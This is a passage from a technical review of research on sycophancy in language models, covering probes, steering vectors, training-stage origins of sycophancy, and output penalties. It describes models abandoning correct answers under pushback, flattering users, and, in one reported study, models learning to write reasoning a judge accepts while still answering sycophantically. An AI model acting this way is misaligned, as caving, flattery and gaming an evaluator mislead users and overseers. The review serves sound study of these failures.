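Praise may itself have several components. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by the same first author, distinguishes praise of a person, their process, and its outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise is of outcomes. Vennemeyer and colleagues built their direction from phrases that praise the user, such as "You are fantastic." It is unclear whether that direction would also detect praise of an outcome, such as a model calling a mediocre business plan superb.

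### Facts and opinions

Agreement also divides into further types, at least in some models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, presented in July 2026) compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the assistant then either concedes or doesn't. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts from a neutral position, and the comparison is based on whether it adopts the user's view as its own after the user objects.

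GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchanges, and the objection came from a list of ten stock phrases. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final replies, which GPT-5 labeled. A human annotator checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 88% of them. The team kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each model and type, then trained probes on one type and tested them on both. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

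| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on opinions | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When a probe fitted on factual disputes or opinions was tested on the other type, its AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama. In Llama, a probe fitted on factual disputes had an AUROC of 0.61 on opinions, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

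The probe results are correlational, but the steering results agreed with them. In Gemma, the steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the opinion vector shifted factual sycophancy by up to 64 percentage points, nearly as much as the factual vector's 68. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and the factual vector shifted opinion sycophancy by up to 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector.

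The result for Gemma may be partly due to wording. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the probes. In the paper's examples, Gemma's sycophantic replies on both types begin by telling users they are right to object, and its firm replies begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." A detector of stock phrases would therefore transfer well between the two. Wording explains the steering results less easily, although steering that makes Gemma open with a concession would probably also raise both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, the probes outscored the word classifier by a somewhat larger margin, 0.03 to 0.08.

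Despite the poor transfer, an auditor can use a single probe for both types of sycophancy, but it should be trained on both rather than assumed to carry over from one to the other. In Llama, a probe trained this way scored 0.92 on each type. Separate directions did help with control, however. A combined vector could lower Llama's sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before too many replies became impossible to classify, while two vectors applied together reached 9% and 7%. Some of that gain is expected, because two adjustable strengths allow more combinations to be tried.

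Two models are too few to show whether Gemma or Llama is more typical. Some models may not have even one good direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in to pushback, and its behavioral tests also suggest that sycophancy is fragmented.

### Sycophancy with different motives

*Gotta Catch them all* divides sycophancy by its apparent motive. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, with system prompts for three personas. One persona agrees out of warmth, one flatters to win approval, and one yields to avoid conflict. To isolate the shift each persona produced, the researchers subtracted the model's activation under a neutral prompt from its activation under the persona prompt for the same situation.

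Linear probes distinguished the three shifts perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a language model that saw only the replies picked the correct condition out of five 57.8% of the time. The probes' perfect score could simply reflect which system prompt the model had read. Probes also reached 96.7% when the situations alone induced the behavior, but the researchers acknowledge that patterns in the situations' wording could explain this result.

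In their experiments, the three modes shared one dominant direction and differed along weaker ones. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioral shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Yet removing the directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. The directions were enough to produce much of the behavior but were hardly necessary for it, so a lower reading along them may not mean that the behavior has weakened.

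Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's swap test supported the same conclusion, but the removal here was fairly weak because it affected only the last token at that layer. Later layers could have recovered the information from earlier tokens. The study also covers only one model, and the researchers chose the three modes in advance, so there may be others. They didn't test whether steering can turn one mode into another.

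### The right answer under pressure

These studies divide sycophancy by the model's behavior. Other studies examine what happens to the right answer when the model gives the user's answer instead. If the model still encodes the right answer, a fix doesn't need to teach it new facts, but a probe for truth might give the same results before and after the fix.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions and added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the user always chose a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Claiming expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model, but agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the prompt stated the opinion in the first person than when it attributed the same opinion to someone else.

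To see where the answer changes, the team used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there. This gives each option $x$ a raw score $l_x$, which they rescaled at every layer:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four raw scores, so the highest option scores 1 and the lowest 0. The team added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were similar with and without the user's opinion through layer 10. They separated between layers 16 and 19, moving toward the right answer without the opinion and toward the user's answer with it.

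The layer-by-layer scores show that, with the opinion present, the model doesn't develop a strong preference for the right answer at any layer. The opinion seems to stop that preference from forming, which is a weaker claim than the title's suggestion that the model reaches the truth and then overrides it. The right answer could still be encoded in a form that a trained probe would find, since the logit lens shows only what the final readout would express. These scores are also correlational.

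The team tested causation with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Copying from the run with the plain question into the run with the user's opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last layer, where the activation feeds directly into the readout, so swapping it is close to swapping the answers. A patch near layer 19 would have better tested where the user's opinion takes over.

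*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* tests whether models abandon correct answers they have just written. The model answers a question, and the user replies that they don't think that's right. Gemma-3 then abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers, and Llama-3.2 abandoned 51.7%. Steering selected attention heads lowered those rates to 34.4% and 25.0%.

That is causal evidence that the heads affect whether a model keeps a correct answer when challenged. In Llama, random directions in attention heads also lowered the rate, to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement might come from disturbing the heads in any direction. In Gemma, random directions raised it slightly. The benefit on other questions varied by benchmark. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on one exam benchmark, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on a science benchmark.

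The attention heads that best predict caving attend most to the user's objection and the model's own apology, and less to earlier parts of the conversation. This would explain how a correct answer can lose its influence while still in the context. However, the attention patterns are correlational evidence, and the researchers treat them as such.

### Agreement that builds during reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so researchers can look more closely at when the answer changes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) tested four of these models on science questions that each model usually answered correctly when asked neutrally. The conversation first established that the user had a personal stake in the topic, and then the user suggested a wrong answer.

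For each sentence $s_k$ in the reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from the text before it and 20 from the text including it. If $A$ is the share of continuations that end in the right answer, the importance of the sentence is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = A(s_{1:k-1}) - A(s_{1:k})$$

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if it lowers that share by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model was leaning toward the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it wrote a sentence about the user's village and began to favor tidal waves.

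This is causal evidence about individual sentences, since the continuations differ only in whether the sentence is present. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, 87% of the sycophantic traces contained at least one sentence with this much influence, compared with 13% of the correct ones. The individual labels may be noisy, though. Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 traces, and only 101 of those traces ended sycophantically. That count is surprisingly high, because accuracy can't fall by half repeatedly within a trace unless it recovers in between.

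The activation results are correlational. Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted sycophancy with 55% to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. At the end of the anchor sentence, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. The rise supports a gradual build-up, but 68% is high enough to suggest that some of the tendency is already present when reasoning starts. The result is also compatible with Chen, Ying and colleagues' finding that the last token of the prompt already encodes the user's opinion, because a model can encode an opinion before it is committed to agreeing with it.

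Duszenko suggests that sycophancy leaves a trace in the activations because the model has to suppress the correct answer, but this remains a hypothesis. In the Llama model, probes identified anchors with 91.9% accuracy, against 76.7% for a classifier that used only the text, so the activations carried information that the text didn't. In Falcon-H1R, which combines a transformer with another architecture, the text classifier was more accurate, at 75.9% against 67.2% for the probes. Duszenko attributes this to Falcon storing the signal in parts that the probes didn't measure, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of this.

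### What a single probe can miss

Many fixes train on examples in which a user states a false belief and the model does not agree. If the direction for praise is nearly perpendicular to the direction for agreement, as it was in all five models that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined, such a fix could reduce agreement without changing praise. A probe fitted to agreement would detect the improvement but not the remaining praise. This is a prediction about training, since the evidence comes from steering finished models. Training changes many weights at once and might reduce both behaviors, or replace one with the other.

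An audit can check whether one direction captures sycophancy by fitting and reporting separate probes for agreement with false claims, agreement with opinions, praise of the user and praise of the user's work. It should also measure agreement with true claims, to detect a fix that has only made the model disagree more. The auditor should steer each behavior separately and score all of them each time. A truth probe can't replace any of these measurements, since a model may represent the right answer accurately and still give the user's answer.

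Separate readings can still miss some changes, because a fix can work through a direction that none of the probes covers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that Kelkar and colleagues steered models with persona vectors for doubt and scrutiny, which reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a dedicated sycophancy vector did. Those persona directions were largely independent of the sycophancy direction, so a model can become less sycophantic while its reading on a sycophancy probe hardly changes.

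## How the direction moves through the stages of training

A fix for sycophancy usually adds another round of training to a model that has already had several. To tell what the fix did, an auditor needs to know how sycophancy readings change during ordinary training. This requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and most developers don't release them. Two 2026 studies used models with released checkpoints, but their results differ on which stage makes a model sycophantic.

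### Following one trait across checkpoints

An auditor can carry one direction from checkpoint to checkpoint or extract a new one each time, and the two methods measure different things. Suppose every checkpoint reads the same flattering texts and the same plain ones. Let $\Delta_t$ be the average activation on the flattering texts minus the average on the plain ones at checkpoint $t$. A freshly extracted difference-of-means direction is $\Delta_t$ itself, so the gap between the two sets along it is simply its length. Along the unit direction $\hat v_0$ from the first checkpoint, the gap is

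$$\langle \Delta_t, \hat v_0\rangle = \lVert \Delta_t\rVert \cos\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the old direction and the new one. The fixed reading can therefore fall for two reasons. The model may separate flattery from plain text less than it did, or it may separate them just as well along a direction that has turned.

Suppose the difference is (5, 0) before a stage of training and (3, 4) after it. Its length is 5 both times, but the reading along the old direction drops from 5 to 3. An auditor who used only the old direction would report a 40% reduction in something the model represents as strongly as before. If the auditor instead used only a newly extracted direction, they would see no change and miss that the direction had rotated. Reporting both readings and the cosine between the two directions (0.6 here) avoids both mistakes.

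The texts have to stay the same across stages, or a change in what the model writes can't be told apart from a change in its weights. Even the prompts are hard to keep the same at the start of training, because a base model has only learned to continue text and doesn't understand the chat format. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave base models five worked examples instead of the chat format.

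Each projection reading also needs a behavioral score for comparison, because monitoring training with a persona vector assumes that the two move together. If SFT makes a model's replies more sycophantic, the projection should rise too. Neither of the two studies tests this assumption for sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, followed behavior through every stage but not the projection on a fixed direction. Yang and colleagues also followed behavior, but they extracted directions only from the base and final checkpoints and used them to score training data, so their results don't show how a projection changes through the stages in between.

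Evidence is mixed on whether a direction stays the same through training. Yang and colleagues cite work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found that persona vectors have largely formed and become stable by early mid-training, a phase between pretraining and chat training. That would suggest the direction changes little afterward, but Yang and colleagues' own results give this less support. They ranked each model's training datasets by average projection, once using the base model and its direction and once using the final model and its direction. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.91 for OLMo 3, 0.66 for SmolLM3 and only 0.18 for Tülu 3. For Tülu 3, an auditor would have suspected quite different data depending on which of the two rankings they used. A change in the direction isn't the only possible explanation, because the two rankings also used different models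 and, for SmolLM3, different layers.

### The jump at preference training

Blank and colleagues measured only whether a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects without proposing another answer. They used 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." They tested these on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that all 49 checkpoints in the study answered correctly, so the questions were fairly easy.

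The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% of the time after DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. After a last stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically, the rate was 33.0%.

OLMo 3's preference data comes mostly from two sources of 125,000 pairs each. In the first, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse replies from those written by a pool of 23 open models. In the second, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen reply, and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two teachers.

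Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on each half of the dataset separately. The switching rate was 21.1% after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone and 38.1% after training on the delta-learning pairs alone. The 38.1% figure comes from the full results (the paper's text gives 35%) and is higher than the rate after training on the complete dataset.

Results from a second model family support the idea that the data matters more than DPO itself. Tülu 3, an open training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, used only GPT-judged pairs, and its switching rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% at DPO. With the same prompts but replies written by the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

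### Learning the contrast between strong and weak models

Blank and colleagues propose that the student picks up the difference between its teachers, including differences that nobody intended to teach. Solving the earlier formula for ideal preference training for $r$ gives the reward implicit in DPO. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is $\beta \ln(\pi_*(y)/\pi_0(y))$, so it is high for replies that training has made more likely. If model $C$ writes every chosen reply and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, so training favors replies that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. For sycophancy, the team approximated this reward by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the two teachers switch their answers. On their test, Qwen3-32B switched its answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

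The result follows from the formula only if the student generalizes the contrast to conversations in which a user disputes a fact. The formula concerns replies like those in the training pairs, which contain hardly any such conversations.

The team tested this explanation by training 15 more students on replies from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' switching rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). Reversing the original labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B supplied the chosen replies, cut the switching rate to 0.6%.

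Stronger models are often more sycophantic on this test, however, so the log-ratio partly stands in for a gap in ability. A few pairs separate the two:

| Chosen / rejected teacher | Teachers' switching rates | Log-ratio | Student's switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B / Qwen3-32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
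| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B / OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B / OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |

Qwen3-14B is more capable than Qwen3-4B but slightly less sycophantic. Training a student to prefer the 14B model's replies nearly doubled its sycophancy rate from 12.5%, and training it to reject them roughly halved the rate. The teachers' sycophancy predicts the opposite. This would happen if the student learned what distinguishes strong models from weak ones. In OLMo 2, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and training the student to prefer its replies did raise the student's rate, as the log-ratio predicts.

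The overall correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher with the extreme rate, which appears in six of the pairs. Across the other ten, the published figures give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2. Swapping the teachers changes the student a lot, which is good evidence that the contrast between them produces the student's sycophancy. The evidence that this effect comes from the teachers' own sycophancy, rather than from some other difference between them, is weaker.

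The contrast between chosen and rejected replies seems important. Training OLMo 3 by SFT on the chosen replies alone raised switching only to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected replies all raised it to at least 32.4%. One of these, APO-Down, damaged the model enough that about half its answers contained no readable choice, so its 44.5% is weak evidence.

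### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is mostly not the cause of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, at the base, SFT, preference-training and final checkpoints. They used three benchmarks: SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals; a set of questions about opinions the user has already stated; and ELEPHANT, which tests for social sycophancy.

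In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% of what the model scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On ELEPHANT, SFT usually produced the largest increase. The share of OLMo 3's advice that emotionally validated the user rose from 26.4% in the base model to 83.9% after SFT, compared with 19.3% for human advice.

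The 92% figure understates how much the later stages contributed. On the opinion benchmark, a model that sides with the user half the time is neutral, so only the part of a score above 50% counts as sycophancy. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so SFT accounts for about 83% of its sycophancy after DPO. OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after SFT and 93.5% at the end of training, so SFT accounts for about 68% of its final sycophancy. Most of the remaining increase in OLMo 3 came from reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

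The team then used a sycophancy direction to look for the cause in the training data. To compute the direction, they used 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two options, A and B. For each question, they recorded the activation at the answer letter twice, once with the letter that agrees with the user and once with the other. The direction is the average difference between the two activations. A was the agreeing letter in exactly half the questions, so the direction shouldn't simply encode a preference for A. To score a training example, they averaged the activations over its reply, subtracted the average for all the training data, and projected the result onto the direction.

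Preference data scored about the same as SFT data in SmolLM3, lower in Tülu 3 and higher in OLMo 3 (an average of 0.066, compared with 0.052 for SFT data). SFT used from 7 times as many examples as preference training in Tülu 3 to 43 times as many in SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model were SFT datasets. The team concludes that a model gets most of its exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

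Exposure may be a poor guide to effect, though. Blank and colleagues' comparison on OLMo 3 suggests that a preference pair can teach more sycophancy than its chosen reply does alone. It is also doubtful that the direction measures only sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consisted of grade-school math problems about invented people, such as a beef farmer who weighs his cows. These problems aren't sycophantic in any ordinary sense, and Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named individuals and positive words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may have picked up tone because they extracted it at a single letter and then measured it across whole replies.

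Steering experiments give mixed evidence that the direction represents sycophancy. Adding the direction raised a judge's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, at the layer used for scoring data, adding it raised the score only from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting it lowered the score to 16.2. The readings are therefore least reliable for OLMo 3, the model on which the two studies disagree most.

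### Chosen and rejected replies

A dataset's average score matters less to DPO than the difference within each pair, because DPO trains on the contrast. Yang and colleagues measured this as well:

| Preference data | Chosen minus rejected, final model | Chosen minus rejected, base model |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

Chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones in every case, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. The base model had not yet trained on these pairs, so training on them did not cause the difference. The preference data therefore did favor the direction, which fits poorly with the paper's title. However, the effect was small, and in OLMo 3 the median difference was zero.

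The tilt only partly predicted behavior. It was about the same size in Tülu 3 as in OLMo 3, yet in both studies DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer. On the opinion benchmark, however, Tülu 3 became 7.2 points more sycophantic. The direction came from that benchmark's questions, so it may track agreement with opinions and be a poor measure of caving on facts. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn's work on separate directions for facts and opinions in Llama makes this more plausible, because Tülu 3 is built on a Llama model.

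### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies tested the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. The table gives sycophancy rates in percent. The rows on switching show results from Blank and colleagues, and the other rows show results from Yang and colleagues.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, switching when the user names no answer | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
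| OLMo 3, switching when the user names a wrong answer | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| OLMo 3, SycEval | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3, opinions | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3, ELEPHANT | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, switching when the user names no answer | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3, switching when the user names a wrong answer | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3, SycEval | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, opinions | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
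| Tülu 3, ELEPHANT | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The two teams' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, and both teams found that it made Tülu 3 give way less on factual questions. They differ on the size of the effect. In OLMo 3, DPO multiplied one rate by 2.5 and barely changed the others.

Much of this probably depends on whether the user names an answer. SycEval's rebuttals always name one, sometimes supported by invented expertise or a made-up citation. Blank and colleagues ran a side test with six objections that named a wrong option, and the jump at DPO vanished because the SFT checkpoint already gave in almost every time. A ceiling effect can't explain everything, since OLMo 3's rate had plenty of room to rise on SycEval. DPO raised that rate from 46.9% to 53.5% on math questions and lowered it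 from 86.7% to 82.2% on medical ones, and the two changes nearly cancel in the average.

OLMo 3 may have learned to adopt a user's answer by the end of SFT, then learned during DPO to withdraw its own answer when told it was wrong. That would fit both sets of results. The two behaviors can also move in opposite directions. With the Qwen teachers, the retrained Tülu 3's switching rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0% when the user named no answer but fell from 71.4% to 59.7% when the user named one. A sycophancy probe that covered both behaviors could therefore show no change.

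SmolLM3 is harder to explain by teacher contrast. One of its two preference datasets is labeled with the same Qwen teachers, 32B and 0.6B, yet the model's SycEval score fell from 53.4% to 48.0% during preference training. But that dataset trained the model's reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off for the test, and the test prompts included wrong answers.

### Why filtering may not reach the cause

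Blank and colleagues found almost no sycophantic examples to remove from OLMo 3's preference data, although data fixes normally rely on the assumption that such examples exist and that removing them will help. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn. Eleven examples in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give way to a false claim in any of them.

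A language model also judged how far each reply endorsed the user's stance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judged by their text, the pairs should train a model to be honest. Chosen replies scored 0.010 lower than rejected ones on average, and when only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

A penalty on sycophantic text would have the same problem if a developer applied it to these pairs. Preference training uses only the difference in reward between two replies, so subtracting a penalty $\lambda s$ from the reward changes that difference by $-\lambda(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$. If $s$ measures agreement with the user, the change is close to zero on average, and where the user is wrong it mostly strengthens a preference that the data already contains. A penalty on replies that the model writes during training may not have this problem,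 because those replies can be sycophantic.

Activations might identify harmful training examples that look harmless as text. For each pair, Blank and colleagues subtracted the rejected reply's average activation from the chosen one's. They compared the result with a behavior vector, the average change in activations between the SFT and DPO checkpoints as each answered the test questions. Removing the 60,000 best-matching pairs had little effect on sycophancy, though the method's inventors had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63% by filtering out 30,000 pairs. The behavior vector includes everything that DPO changed in those replies, sycophantic or not, so the method may have removed the wrong pairs.

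Other results make it more likely that the cause is spread across many pairs than that the filter was bad. A second selection method scored pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure changed the probability of each reply. Training on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. The amount of data mattered much more. The switching rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random delta-learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 31.1% with 75,000, which is about the same as after the full DPO stage. A filter could therefore remove most of the dataset and still leave enough delta-learning pairs to produce the whole effect.

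Instructing OLMo 3 to yield to pressure raised its switching rate by 16 points. After choosing that instruction, the team also tried telling the model that it was "extremely sycophantic" and always agreed with the user, which raised the rate by only 0.8 points. Persona-vector recipes often use prompts that name the trait in this way, so a direction extracted from OLMo 3 with such prompts might miss the behavior that DPO increased.

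If the contrast between teachers causes the sycophancy, a fix has to change that contrast or what the model learns from it. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which could mean having a judge pick replies from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3 did. Fel and colleagues, who also attribute this sycophancy to the data as a whole, left the pairs unchanged and penalized the model for relying on a sycophancy direction.

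Reversing the teachers cut switching to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any fix, but the reversed model still switched 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong option. Its accuracy on the full exam also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it had learned the weak teacher's wordiness and ran out of space before answering.

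## What happens inside when training penalizes sycophantic text

A developer can penalize sycophancy in the replies the model writes during training, even when the training data contains no sycophantic examples to filter out. A second language model, the judge, scores each reply for sycophancy, and a higher score lowers the reward. This is an output penalty because it depends only on text.

### What the reward leaves open

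The main worry about output penalties is that they reward any text the judge accepts, however the model came to write it. The penalized reward is $r - \lambda s$, as in the reward fixes described earlier, where $s$ is the judge's score. This formula does not include the model's activations. Two models with identical reply probabilities on the training prompts therefore earn the same average reward, even if one no longer relies on the user's opinion and the other still does on unfamiliar prompts.

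Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm in the next two experiments, compares several replies to the same prompt. Each reply gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reply's reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

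Suppose a user says that Nice is the capital of France, and the reward is 1 for a right answer minus the judge's deference score divided by 100. The reply "You're right, it's Nice" scores 100 for deference and gets a reward of −1. The reply "The capital is Nice, the seat of the French government" doesn't mention the user, so the judge might score it 0, which gives a reward of 0. In a group with two replies of each kind, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the second kind has an advantage of +1 and training makes it more likely, even though it agrees with the user just as much. A reply that named Paris would get a higher reward of 1, but only because this reward includes a term for correctness, which isn't available when a user asks whether their business plan is any good.

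Models do find loopholes like this. According to a student report for a Stanford course, when Hadida and colleagues (2026) penalized sycophancy in the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models, the models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted but still gave sycophantic final answers.

A model computes its text from its activations, so if its replies to a fixed prompt change, its activations or the weights that turn them into words must have changed. Wang and colleagues showed that this link is causal by swapping activations between runs, which changed how often the model sided with the user. GRPO also adjusts weights throughout the network, even though its reward is computed from text. Something inside must therefore change, but what changes and where is an open question. The model might stop using the user's opinion when it chooses an answer, or it might settle on agreement as before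 and change only the wording in its last layers. Either change could lower the judge's score.

### An output penalty on Qwen2.5-7B

The Stanford report tested whether a sycophancy persona vector changes along with the text under this kind of training. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 steps, with four replies per prompt, and updated only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Each prompt was a science question with one right and one wrong option, and the user always began by saying they were pretty sure of the wrong one. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and then choose. The student used 1,000 prompts for training and held out another 200.

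The three rewards were

$$R_{\text{base}} = c, \qquad R_{\text{output}} = c - \frac{s}{100}, \qquad R_{\text{combined}} = c - \frac{s}{100} - \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, $s$ is a deference score from 0 to 100 given by GPT-4.1-mini, and $p$ is the reply's projection on the persona vector at layer 20. The constants $\mu = -15.96$ and $\sigma = 2.22$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original model's projections. In a steering check on separate questions, adding twice the vector raised a judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 while the text stayed coherent. The vector can therefore produce sycophancy, but with a starting score of 4 the check could hardly show whether subtracting it removes any.

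The table gives each trained model's change from the original on the 200 held-out prompts.

| Reward | Right answers (percentage points) | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Output penalty, first run | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Output penalty, second run | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Combined penalty | +0.5 | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

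Under the output penalty, the judge's score fell and the projection rose. Both changes were statistically significant in two runs with different random seeds. Trivia accuracy, a measure of general ability, was 49.7% before training and 50.0% after the first run.

The effects are small, however. The projection rose by 0.13 standard deviations in the first run and 0.10 in the second. Rewarding correctness alone had already lowered the judge's score by 2.97 points, so the penalty may account for only 1.5 to 4.5 points of the fall. That range is rough because the student trained the correctness-only model just once. The projection rose more at later layers, but this may only reflect the scale of the activations, which tend to grow as layers add to the residual stream.

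Accuracy is a third measure of sycophancy in this experiment, and it is consistent with the judge's scores. Each question had two options and the user always picked the wrong one, so a gain of 5 to 8 points means that the model endorsed the user's false claim on about 10 to 16 fewer questions. But a model could also score well by always disagreeing with the user. Including prompts in which the user was right would have shown whether the model had become more accurate or just more likely to disagree.

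### Two readings of the same text

To find out whether the rise came from the replies or the weights, the student had the original model read the first run's replies. The new replies projected 0.32 higher than the old ones in the original model and 0.29 higher in the trained model, so the weights contributed −0.03, which is no more than noise. The rise came from the trained model's slightly different text, which projected higher in either model.

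This rules out the most alarming interpretation, in which the model writes plainer text while its changed weights represent more sycophancy than before. The remaining discrepancy is between a judge's ratings and a persona vector's measurements of the same replies.

The rubric scores and the persona vector may disagree because they measure different things. The student wrote the rubric to measure deference to the user's stated belief, after a general flattery rubric gave these brief factual explanations scores near zero. The prompts used to build the persona vector asked for praise, validation and flattery as well as agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for praise and agreement were nearly perpendicular in the models they studied, so replies could become less deferential and a little warmer at the same time. The rubric also gives 50 to a reply that acknowledges the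 user's view but argues for a different conclusion, and 0 to one that disregards the user's belief, so penalizing high scores rewards ignoring the user more than correcting them politely.

Activations and text can disagree even in a model that has not been trained to be less sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* compared an unmodified Gemma model with three modes of sycophancy. Its activations were closest to conflict avoidance, at 84.7%, but its written replies were closest to a different mode, at 54.2%. A disagreement between activations and text after a fix is therefore weak evidence about the fix unless the two agreed beforehand.

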